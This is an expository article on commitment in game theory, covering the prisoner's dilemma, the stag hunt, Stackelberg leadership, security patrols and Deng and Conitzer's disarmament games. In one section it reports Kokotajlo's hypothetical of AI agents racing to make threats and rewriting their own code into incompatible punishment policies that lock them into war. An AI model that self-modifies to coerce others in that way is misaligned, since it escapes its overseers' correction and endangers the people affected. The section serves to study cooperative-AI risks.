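# Commitment as a way out of bad equilibria in games between several agents

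## Games with bad equilibria and what a commitment can change

In game theory, a commitment is a binding restriction that a player puts on their own later choices and that the other players can observe. An army makes a commitment when it burns the bridge behind it, as does a company when it signs an enforceable agreement never to use certain patents against a rival. Commitments are especially interesting when several parties, each acting sensibly in its own interest, end up in an outcome that all of them would gladly leave. For example, two countries may keep paying for weapons that both would rather scrap, because whichever scraps them first becomes vulnerable to attack. Economists have studied commitment since the 1950s, and AI researchers have since begun to study it in software agents that interact with one another.

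### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of such a situation is a normal-form game, in which all players choose one action at the same time and a table gives everyone's payoffs. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome overall, so it already includes any guilt the player would feel about cheating. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). The payoffs below are from Deng and Conitzer's *Disarmament Games* (2017), with Row's payoff first in each cell.

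| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gains exactly 1 by defecting in either case. The gain is the same if Row is unsure what Column will do, or if Column uses a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions with stated probabilities (a pure strategy always picks the same action). If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1 from defecting. The game is symmetric, so Column also gains 1 by defecting, whatever Row does.

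A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only one, since every other cell contains a cooperating player who would gain 1 by switching, and the calculation with q rules out mixed strategies. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that theorists rely on the concept because a prediction that was not an equilibrium would fail if everybody believed it, as at least one player would then prefer to do something else.

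Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would nevertheless raise each player's payoff from 1 to 3. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, but neither player can bring it about alone. Game theorists call a game a social dilemma when each player's self-interested choice leads to an outcome worse for all than one they could have reached together, as it does here.

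### The stag hunt

People can also be stuck in a bad outcome when a good equilibrium is available. The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Myerson presents it as a choice between approaching another person in a friendly or an aggressive way. His payoffs, divided by ten to put them on the scale of the table above, are these:

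| | Column friendly | Column aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Row friendly | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Row aggressive | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each player does best by matching the action they expect from the other, since friendliness yields 5 rather than 4 against a friendly player, and aggression yields 2 rather than 0 against an aggressive one. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are therefore both Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which each player is friendly with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between the two actions.

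Rational players can settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both of them. Myerson argues that theorists who assume they will always reach the better one would overlook social pathologies that really occur. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs every day to play this game. Everyone on one island expects friendliness, while everyone on the other expects aggression and stays poor, despite being just as rational and having the same opportunities. A reformer on the poor island who acted friendly would get 0 instead of 2. To escape, the islanders must change what they all expect of each other, which he thinks takes someone they already recognise as a leader.

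A commitment by one player would also lead both to the better equilibrium. If Row could visibly give up the aggressive action, Column would get 5 by being friendly and 4 by being aggressive, so Column would be friendly and both would get 5. The same commitment fails in the prisoner's dilemma. If Row is bound to cooperate, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so Column defects and Row gets 0. A player in the stag hunt needs only assurance that the other will be friendly, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma who is sure the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

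### Guarantees and empty threats

Whether players will stick to a plan depends partly on what each could get by abandoning it. A player's security level is the highest expected payoff they can guarantee whatever the other players do. For two players, Deng and Conitzer write it as the maximum, over the player's own mixed strategies, of the minimum expected payoff over the opponent's mixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Row cooperates with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p when Column cooperates and 1 − p when Column defects. The second is always lower, so Row can guarantee only 1 − p. This is largest at p = 0, so Row's security level is 1.

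Row's best guarantee in this game comes from a pure strategy, but in other games a player can guarantee more by randomizing. For example, a player who wins 1 for correctly guessing which side of a coin the opponent has hidden can guarantee nothing with a fixed guess, but an average of one half by guessing at random. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, an opponent in a two-player game can hold a player down to the security level but no lower, so holding a player to that level is the worst punishment available for breaking an agreement.

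A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat of punishment that would not be worth carrying out. In an example from the teaching text *Strategic moves and commitment*, a customer threatens to complain about bad service. Complaining would leave the customer with −1 and keeping quiet with 1. The company earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good service. If we also assume that a complaint would leave the company with less than 1, it is a Nash equilibrium for the company to give good service and the customer to plan to complain otherwise. The company does not want to provoke a complaint, and the customer, who receives good service, never has to carry out the plan. But if the service were bad, the customer would keep quiet. The equilibrium is therefore not subgame perfect, because subgame perfection requires that threats also be worth carrying out if the moment came.

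Promises can be empty in the same way. Suppose that Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma twice, and Row promises to cooperate in the second round if Column cooperates in the first. Column has no reason to believe this, because Row gains by defecting in the last round whatever happened before. Myerson shows that if the second round is a stag hunt instead, Row can believably promise to be friendly after cooperation and threaten to be aggressive after defection. Both are believable because the stag hunt has one equilibrium in which both players are friendly and another in which both are aggressive. The threat of the bad equilibrium supports cooperation in the first round, since with the payoffs in the two tables, a player who defects gains 1 in that round but loses 3 in the next.

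### Schelling's argument

Players who have no such second round must find another way to make their words believable. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea of commitment came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself. His argument starts from the fact that losing an option can help a player in a game, because the other players respond to what that player is able to do and may respond more favorably once the option is gone. A person deciding alone can never gain this way, because they could always have left the option unused.

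Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, works through the sale of a house. The seller knows that the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so she won't believe him if he says his limit is $16,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. The seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet gets the buyer the lower price by making higher prices worse for him.

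This buyer wins at the seller's expense, and most of Schelling's essay concerns bargains in which more for one side means less for the other. The same power to commit can help both sides escape a bad outcome when it takes the form of a promise. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation, because nobody would lend to a corporation that they could not take to court. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. Both of them want the release, but the prisoner, once free, would have every reason to go to the police. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might ensure his own silence by doing something in front of the captor that he could be blackmailed for.

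### When a commitment works

A restriction changes what others do only if they can observe it, if it is binding, and if it is in place before they act. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and whoever swerves loses, illustrates these conditions. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. If the other driver does not see this, the first has gained nothing and can no longer swerve. A spare wheel under the seat would undo the commitment. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

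Schelling's essay has a commercial example of each of these failures. The house buyer's bet can fail because the seller can approach the third party, offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The bet then only shifts the bargaining to the seller and the third party. Timing goes wrong when two people negotiate by post and each signs a final offer before the other's letter arrives. They have then bound themselves to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. Real commitments also vary in strength. Union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation make it harder for themselves to settle low, but neither side knows exactly how much harder. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and he concluded that who can commit, and how, is mostly an empirical question.

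### Kinds of commitment

A player can commit to an action (Row will cooperate), commit to a mixed strategy (Row will cooperate with probability 2/3), or ban some of their own actions and choose freely among the rest. In a game with two actions, banning one is the same as committing to the other, so bans are a separate tool only when a player has three or more actions or can cap the probability of an action without ruling it out. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call the removal of options a "hard" device, and use "soft" for devices that leave every option open but change the payoffs, such as a penalty for non-compliance.

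Payments are soft in this sense, and they can achieve things a ban cannot. Suppose Row commits to paying Column 1.5 whenever Column cooperates. Column now gets 4.5 instead of 4 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, so Column cooperates. Row's best reply is to defect and pay, which leaves Row with 2.5 and Column with 1.5. Row's commitment makes both players better off than they would be under mutual defection, though their total of 4 is less than the 6 from mutual cooperation.

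The form of a commitment affects what it can achieve. A player can make a unilateral commitment alone, but a multilateral one, such as a contract, takes effect only when several parties consent. Commitments can also be unconditional, holding whatever the others do, or conditional on what the other players commit to. For example, Row might commit to cooperate if Column makes the matching pledge. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unconditional restriction of one's own actions leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas conditional commitments can make it an equilibrium. Several unilateral pledges can also work together somewhat like a treaty. Dafoe and colleagues cite the compact among American states that pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states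 do the same.

Players can also bind themselves in one step or in many. In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studied a single round in which players commit to some of their strategies and then play using only those. In *Bilateral commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) let two players rule out actions over several stages. For some games, the players could reach outcomes that dominate every Nash equilibrium of the original game, but in their model a longer process made no further outcomes reachable. Extra rounds can matter in the disarmament games of Deng and Conitzer, where players take turns giving up strategies. Schelling had already seen an advantage in small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, whoever pays second is tempted to cheat. If they split the gifts into a long series of small ones, neither risks losing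 more than one instalment.

### Talk and outside rules

Cheap talk means messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the other player says or intends. In the stag hunt, a shared announcement might change what both players expect, but the payoffs give them reason to doubt it. A player who plans to be aggressive gets 4 if the other is friendly and 2 if not, and so has an incentive to announce friendliness too. A player can remove this doubt by visibly giving up the aggressive action.

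Like a commitment, a rule imposed by an authority changes the players' options, but it does not need their consent. It can also take away their power to commit. Schelling's example is the compulsory secret ballot, which prevents voters from proving how they voted. This protects voters whom others might force to vote their way, though it also hinders anyone who would like to sell a vote.

In practice the two overlap, because courts enforce many commitments. Myerson objects that appealing to the state doesn't explain what commits judges and officials to punishing people who break contracts and leaving alone those who keep them. His answer is that officials would lose their privileged position if they neglected their duties, and that they hold it only as long as people in general recognise them as its holders. An enforceable contract between two players thus depends on an equilibrium in a much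 larger game.

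## What one player gains by committing alone

In the simplest model of commitment, only one player can commit. Row picks a strategy and cannot change it, then Column sees the choice and plays a best reply. Economists call Row the leader and Column the follower. They name the model after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied markets where one firm sets its output before its rival does.

### A worked game

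*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains the leader's advantage with a game that has the following payoffs, except that Row's are all one lower in the paper.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If neither player can commit, Row plays Up, which gives Row 1 more than Down whatever Column does. Column expects this and plays Left, so in the only equilibrium Row gets 2 and Column gets 1.

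Suppose Row commits to Down. Column then gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so Column plays Right. Row gets 3 instead of 2 and Column still gets 1, which makes the change a Pareto improvement. Announcing Down without committing to it would achieve nothing, because Column knows that Row would still gain 1 by switching to Up at the last moment.

Row can do better still with a mixed strategy. Suppose Row commits to playing Up with probability p. Column's expected payoff is p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Column prefers Right as long as p is below one half. Row's expected payoff is then 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so Row wants p as high as possible without making Column switch to Left. At exactly one half, Column expects 0.5 from either action. Row's expected payoff is 3.5 if Column plays Right, but only 1.5 if Column plays Left. Row can avoid depending on how Column breaks the tie by setting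 p at 0.49, for an expected payoff of 3.49.

Column has to see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If Row tossed a coin in advance and Column saw how it landed, Column would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. Row would then average 2.5, which is less than Row would get by committing to Down.

When Row gains half a point by mixing, Column loses half a point. The two payoffs add up to 4 whenever Column plays Right, so as Row goes from 3 to 3.5, Column goes from 1 to 0.5, which is less than Column would get if neither player could commit. Column can guarantee 0.5, its security level, by choosing between Left and Right at random, so Row has pushed Column's payoff as low as possible. Only the commitment to Down leaves neither player worse off, but a self-interested Row who can commit to probabilities will not choose it.

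### Banning actions instead

Row has less power if it can only ban actions. Banning Up leaves Down, which gives Row 3. Banning Down leaves Up, which gives Row 2, the same as doing nothing. Neither ban reaches 3.5. A rule capping the probability of Up at one half would, because Row always wants to play Up as often as the rule allows, and Column can work that out. Deng and Conitzer note that, in general, a ban by one player alone is usually weaker than a commitment to a single mixed strategy.

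When Row has more than two actions, a ban also leaves Column guessing which of the remaining actions Row will take, and that guess can hurt Row. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader who must publicly commit to one set of actions from a fixed list before both players act at the same time. The leader never does better than by committing to an exact action, and sometimes does worse than with no commitment at all.

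In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each would produce 5/11 if neither could commit. The leading firm must first commit to one of two sets: quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, or all other quantities up to 5/3. In one equilibrium it chooses the first set and produces 1/3, earning about a third less than it would without commitment. It avoids the second set, even though that set contains 5/11, because the rival would then expect it to produce only 1/8 and would produce a lot itself. The leading firm would then want to produce about 0.23, but the second set excludes that quantity. Its best choice within the set is 1/8, so the rival's expectation would be correct. This loss depends on the leader having to choose one of the two sets. A leader who can also keep every option open can always secure at least the lowest payoff it could have had in an equilibrium without commitment.

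### Computing the best commitment

The worked game is small enough to solve by eye. For larger games, *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives a method that finds, for each of the follower's actions, the most the leader could get from a mixed strategy to which that action is a best reply. Each of these calculations is a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and computers solve even large ones quickly. The leader then commits to the mixed strategy that gives it the highest payoff across all the calculations.

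In the worked game there are two programs:

- To make Left a best reply, Row needs p ≥ 1/2. Row's payoff of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p is then largest at p = 1, where it is 2.
- To make Right a best reply, Row needs p ≤ 1/2. Row's payoff of 3 + p is then largest at p = 1/2, where it is 3.5.

Row therefore aims for Right and commits to half Up and half Down. Trying out many mixed strategies would be a cruder method, and it soon becomes impractical: a leader with ten actions who considered only whole percentages would have over four trillion mixed strategies to check. As Conitzer points out, the best commitment in a two-player game is also easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody has found a method that is fast on every game. However, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment becomes hard in general when the leader is unsure of the follower's payoffs.

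### When leading cannot hurt

Committing to a pure strategy can backfire, as committing to Rock would in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but committing to play each move with probability 1/3 does no harm. More generally, the leader in a two-player game can commit to their own part of any Nash equilibrium. The follower's part is still a best reply, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff. A different commitment may give the leader more.

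von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a version of this that does not rely on friendly ties. Depending on how the follower breaks ties, the leader may end up with any of a range of payoffs, and they showed that this range is at least as good for the leader as the corresponding range of Nash equilibrium payoffs. The same is true of correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. They also found that most of these conclusions fail with three or more players. Even with two, the result protects only the leader, as Column's half point in the worked game shows.

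Ties still matter for what a leader should do. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a best commitment unstable if the follower has another, equally good reply that would leave the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The worked game shows why, since Row keeps raising p until Column is indifferent, and Column then loses nothing by choosing the reply that is worse for Row.

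Backing off slightly solves this only if Column never makes mistakes. At p = 0.49, Column loses just 0.02 by playing Left instead of Right, but Row's expected payoff falls from 3.49 to 1.49. At p = 0.4, Row can expect at most 3.4, but Column would lose 0.2 by making the same mistake and so is less likely to make it. How far to back off depends on how careful Column is, which the payoff table doesn't show.

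### Security patrols

The main practical use of these methods is in security. A defender has too few guards to cover every target, and an attacker can watch before choosing where to strike. If the guards always stand at the same terminal, the attacker goes to another, so the defender commits to a random schedule whose probabilities reflect what is at stake at each target. Bulinski and colleagues list systems built on this model for checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, air marshal scheduling, US Coast Guard patrols, ticket inspection on public transport and wildlife protection.

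A single patrol doesn't reveal the probabilities the defender used to choose it. Deng and Conitzer note that commitments to mixed strategies usually rest on reputation, which suits a defender who patrols every day in front of people who can keep a record. It often makes no difference to the defender whether the attacker is watching. Conitzer reports that in a broad class of security games, the defender's best commitment is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. The main requirement is that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them.

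In these applications the leader uses commitment to do better against an adversary. They are good evidence that organisations can compute and use mixed commitments, but they provide little evidence about whether commitment can get two parties out of an outcome both dislike.

### Why one commitment fails in the prisoner's dilemma

A leader gains by changing what the follower wants to do. Row can't do this in the prisoner's dilemma, even by committing to a mixed strategy, because Column gains 1 by defecting whatever Row does. Row's best commitment is therefore to defect, which Row would have done anyway.

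*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the leader model by letting the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. With the payoffs used here, Row does best by committing to defect and to pay Column 1 point for cooperating, or slightly more to break the tie. As in the worked game, the leader takes the whole gain, because Row keeps 3 of the 4 points while Column gets 1, the same as it would get under mutual defection.

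For both players to reach 3, Column has to commit too. The players might take turns giving up actions, or one might make a commitment that depends on the other's.

### Chicken

When both players can commit, it matters who commits first. The game of Chicken shows this most clearly. In the version used here, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4, and each driver gets 0 if they crash.

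| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, so there are two pure equilibria, one in which Row wins and one in which Column does. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each swerves half the time. Each driver's expected payoff is then 2, and they crash one time in four.

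If only Row can commit, Row goes straight and gets 4, while Column swerves and gets 1, which is again the follower's security level.

Now suppose both drivers can commit, and each must decide whether to throw away the steering wheel or wait, without seeing the other's decision. If only one throws it away, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, both get 0. If both wait, they play the ordinary game, and we assume they play its mixed equilibrium, where each expects 2. A driver who thinks the other will wait prefers to commit (4 instead of 2), and a driver who thinks the other will commit prefers to wait (1 instead of 0), so the decision to commit is itself a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 2/3 and expects 4/3, and they crash with probability 17/36. Both are worse off than if neither could commit, even though each would gain from being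 the only one who could.

Differences between the players can sometimes settle who leads, though two identical drivers have no such differences. Suppose two firms with different costs can each fix their output early or wait. Committing early is riskier for the firm with higher costs, which is a reason to expect the lower-cost firm to lead.

### The race to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, has argued that this problem could become serious for advanced AI systems. He considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and so ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent will make a threat whenever it expects the target to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat has been made, giving in has better consequences than resisting. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what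 the others do, so each wants to commit as early as possible.

An agent can be in the first mover's position before it has acted. If a second agent works out what the first will commit to, perhaps by studying its code, and takes that commitment as given, the second agent becomes the follower. Thinking about the other agents can therefore be a disadvantage, so each agent has an incentive to commit before it has thought much, even though together they would do better to learn more first.

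Hasty commitments are dangerous because they can turn out to be incompatible. Schelling's two negotiators, whose letters crossed in the post, lost only a sale this way, but the result could be much worse. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each reason briefly about threats and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have picked slightly different standards of a fair bargain, so when they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they are locked into a war that neither wanted.

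One objection is that people rarely ruin each other this way. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at making lifelong commitments, whereas a program might make one by changing its code, and might also be able to prove more easily that it had done so. He adds that concern for reputation, which restrains most human bullies, could be weaker among AI systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long worked on decision theory for AI, answers that races to commit occur only among agents who give in to commitments, and that sensible agents wouldn't give in. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 is fair and the first has committed to demanding $6. The second player can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then gets just under $5 on average, so they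 gain nothing by demanding more than $5, however early they commit. If the demand were $9, the second player would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9.

Faced with a demand for $6, a player who always accepts gets $4, while one who follows Yudkowsky's rule averages about $3.33. Refusing a demand that has already been made loses money, so the rule benefits a player only if others foresee the refusals and ask for less. The rule also requires a view of what is fair, and two players with different views will sometimes end up with nothing. But refusals become frequent only when a demand is far above what the refusing player considers fair, so players who disagree slightly about fairness lose only a little on average.

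Kokotajlo largely accepts this answer for agents who reason that way. But he worries that people might build the narrow calculators he was describing, since under standard game theory players should give a best reply to whatever the others do. It is also unclear how to extend Yudkowsky's rule beyond simple games. Yudkowsky said that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he could not derive a solution from first principles.

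Another reply is that a commitment works only on someone who sees it. A driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold, and if both drivers do, neither has any reason to throw away the steering wheel. But wearing a blindfold in public is itself a commitment to act on what one already believed, and it helps most if the other driver notices it and swerves. If each driver wrongly expects the other to keep watching, both may put on blindfolds and can still crash.

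Kokotajlo has since become somewhat more hopeful. He expects that most real agents, human or artificial, will have some resistance to exploitation, learned or inherited from earlier agents. A bully among them would waste resources on threats that fail and might find the others united against it, so the incentive to commit early to aggressive policies could reverse. How severe the problem is then depends on what the other agents are like. The payoffs in Chicken also suggest this, since throwing away the steering wheel helps only against a driver who will swerve.

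An agent might also be able to commit early without fixing the outcome. It could bind itself to a procedure, such as pooling its knowledge with a future partner's when they meet and dividing the gains by an agreed rule, and keep learning in the meantime. But the partner would have to accept the same procedure, and two agents that had bound themselves to different procedures would face the same problem as in Kokotajlo's example.

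## Taking turns to give up actions

One player's commitment cannot bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Deng and Conitzer studied games in which both players take turns giving up actions, and each sees what the other has given up so far. They call these disarmament games, after the way countries reduce their arsenals in stages so that neither is ever too exposed.

A disarmament game can start from any two-player normal-form game. The players take turns, starting with Row. On each turn, a player either permanently deletes one or more of their own actions, keeping at least one, or chooses Play. Nobody can pass, because deleting nothing counts as choosing Play. Once someone chooses Play, the deletions stop and both players choose simultaneously from their remaining actions. Their payoffs come from the original table, so deleting an action carries no penalty in itself.

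### The Extended Prisoner's Dilemma

Deng and Conitzer's main example adds a third action, called Painful, to the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Painful looks useless. Whatever the other player does, a player gets more from Defect than from Painful or Cooperate, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium and each player gets 1. If only Row can commit, Column defects whatever Row does, so Row still gets at most 1.

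Both players can reach 3 if they take turns:

1. Row deletes Defect. If they played the game at this point, Column would defect and Row would respond with Painful, which pays Row 0.5 where Cooperate would pay 0. Each would get 0.5.
2. Column deletes Defect. Each player now has only Cooperate and Painful. Cooperate is better against a cooperator (3 instead of 0) and against a player who uses Painful (0.1 instead of 0).
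3. Row chooses Play, both players cooperate, and each gets 3.

Neither player wants to stop early. Row would get 1 by choosing Play at the start, and Column would get 0.5 by choosing Play on the second turn. If the process ended right after Row's deletion, each player would get 0.5 instead of 1. Row accepts this because Column then has a good reason to continue.

### Why a bad action helps

The same plan fails in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Once Row has deleted Defect, Row can only cooperate, so Column can choose Play, defect and get 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by disarming. Row can foresee this, so it keeps Defect.

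Painful prevents this by giving Row a way to retaliate. Column can expect only 0.5 from defecting against Painful, and would still be willing to disarm if that payoff were as high as 3. Column's decision depends on Row having Painful available, even though Row never has to use it.

Painful suits this role because Row prefers it to Cooperate against a defector, but prefers Cooperate by a wide margin against a cooperator. Keeping Painful therefore does not tempt Row to spoil the final outcome. A country in a similar position would scrap the weapons that make a surprise attack profitable and keep those that are worth using only in defence. If a game has no action like Painful, the players need some other method, such as limiting the probability of Defect in small steps.

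### When a sequence of deletions holds

Deng and Conitzer give a general test for whether self-interested players could follow a planned sequence of deletions. At every turn, the player about to move could choose Play and guarantee their security level in the game as it then stands. The plan can work only if that security level is never higher than the payoff that player would get under the plan.

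In both versions of the dilemma, the plan promises 3 to each player. These are the security levels at each turn:

| Given up so far | Player to move | Extended version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Row | 0.5 | 1 |
| Row's Defect | Column | 0.5 | 4 |
| Both players' Defect | Row | 0.1 | 3 |

The only figure above 3 is Column's 4 in the ordinary version, and that is where the plan breaks down.

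The condition is necessary because a player who could guarantee more than the plan promises would choose Play and take the guaranteed amount. To show that the condition is also sufficient, Deng and Conitzer describe a punishment for leaving the plan. If a player chooses Play too early, the other player does whatever minimizes the deviator's payoff. If a player deletes the wrong actions, the other player immediately chooses Play and punishes in the same way. By the minimax theorem, this punishment holds the deviator to their security level. Deleting the wrong actions can't have raised that level, because a player with fewer actions can never guarantee more. The deviator therefore gets no more than the plan promised.

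The test applies only to the player about to move, so a plan can pass even if it leaves a player who has just given up an action with a low security level. When Row deletes Defect in the extended game, Row's security level falls from 0.5 to about 0.08. Row is relying on Column's incentive to continue, which would disappear if Column could guarantee itself more than 3.

The test also needs the promised outcome to be a Nash equilibrium of the game that remains after the last deletion, a condition Deng and Conitzer (2018) state explicitly in *Disarmament Games with Resources*. Without this condition, a plan for the ordinary dilemma in which Row chooses Play immediately and both players cooperate would pass, even though each player would then defect. It would pass because Row's security level is 1 and the plan promises 3.

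With the condition added, the test shows that no sequence of deletions leads to cooperation in the ordinary dilemma. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only after both players have given up Defect. One of them must give it up first, and the other can then guarantee itself a payoff of 4.

### How hard it is to find a sequence

The test is quick to apply to a given plan, because a plan can't have more deletions than there are actions and each security level takes one linear program to compute. Finding a plan is harder, since two players with 20 actions each could be left with over a trillion different combinations of remaining actions.

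Deng and Conitzer define two versions of the search problem. DISARM is the problem of deciding, for a given game and target outcome, whether some Nash equilibrium of the disarmament game leads to that outcome. K-DISARM adds a limit of K rounds of deletion. With a limit of one or two rounds, the problem is easy, because each player has at most one turn and must use it to delete every action that has to go. With a limit of three rounds, or with no limit, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding answers in every case would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have no known ones.

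The proof for three rounds turns a known hard problem into a disarmament game. Given a set of points, some of them joined by lines, the problem is to decide whether half of the points can be chosen so that every line has at least one chosen point at its ends. This problem, called balanced vertex cover, is NP-complete.

In the corresponding game, both players have an action that we can call Settle. Row also has one action for each point, and Column has one for each point and one for each line. With n points, the payoffs are as follows:

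- If both settle, each gets 1 − 2/n. This is the target outcome.
- If Column settles, Row gets 2 by playing a point. If Row settles, Column gets 2 by playing a line.
- If Row plays a point and Column plays a line, Column gets 1, unless the point is at one end of the line.
- If both play points, Row gets 1, unless they picked the same point.
- All other payoffs are 0.

Settling is an equilibrium only after Row has given up every point and Column has given up every line. To get there in three rounds, Row must first give up some of the points, then Column must give up all the lines, and then Row must give up the remaining points. The hard part is deciding which points Row should keep after the first round.

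Suppose four points are joined in a ring, 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1, so that the plan promises each player 1/2. If Row keeps points 1 and 3, every line has one of them at an end. Row can then punish Column for keeping the lines by choosing between 1 and 3 at random, which gives Column at most 1/2 on average. But if Row keeps points 1 and 2, neither is on the line from 3 to 4, so Column can guarantee 1 by playing that line.

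Keeping more points doesn't solve the problem. If Row keeps points 1, 2 and 3, it can punish Column, but in the third round it could choose Play and pick one of the three at random. Column could match that point only a third of the time, so Row could guarantee itself an average of at least 2/3 and would not disarm.

Row must therefore keep enough points to deter Column, but few enough that it is still willing to give them up. In this game, the sets that meet both requirements are exactly the balanced vertex covers. If lines joined every pair of the four points, no two points would touch every line, so no three-round plan would work. A longer plan might still work by removing points and lines a few at a time, so Deng and Conitzer modified the construction to prove that the problem is also hard without a limit on rounds.

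NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so some games may still be easy, and a computer can search a small one exhaustively. The full version of the paper also expresses the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software often solves such programs, but it isn't guaranteed to do so quickly. Deng and Conitzer leave algorithms that work well in practice to later research. Until such algorithms exist, two players with many actions could remain in a bad equilibrium because neither can find the way out.

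### Threats nobody would carry out

The test ensures that the plan is a Nash equilibrium of the disarmament game, but not that it is subgame perfect. Deng and Conitzer acknowledge in their 2018 paper that the punishments in their earlier model may be threats that a player would not want to carry out.

The Extended Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem, because Painful is Row's best response if Column keeps Defect. But suppose that using Painful against a defector gave its user −1 instead of 0.5. Row could still limit a defecting Column to 0.5, so the plan would still pass the test. But once Row had given up Defect, it would rather cooperate and get 0 than retaliate and get −1. Column would expect this, keep Defect and get 4, so Row would be unwise to disarm.

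The punishments in the proof are also indiscriminate. A player who gives up more actions than the plan requires triggers the same retaliation as one who refuses to give them up. This is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists, but it is a strange way for people to behave. Both players must also know in advance exactly which actions to give up and when, and the model doesn't include the negotiation in which they would settle this.

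Deng and Conitzer explain that it is hard to require credible punishments in general normal-form games, because finding even one Nash equilibrium of such a game can be hard. Their 2018 paper does study credible punishments, but for players who give up resources instead of individual actions.

### One round or several

Earlier economic models of players who restrict their own actions required credible behaviour from the start. In Renou's single round, both players restrict their actions at the same time. This is enough to improve the outcome of the game used earlier to explain the leader's advantage, where only Row has to delete an action and Column is not tempted to exploit the deletion.

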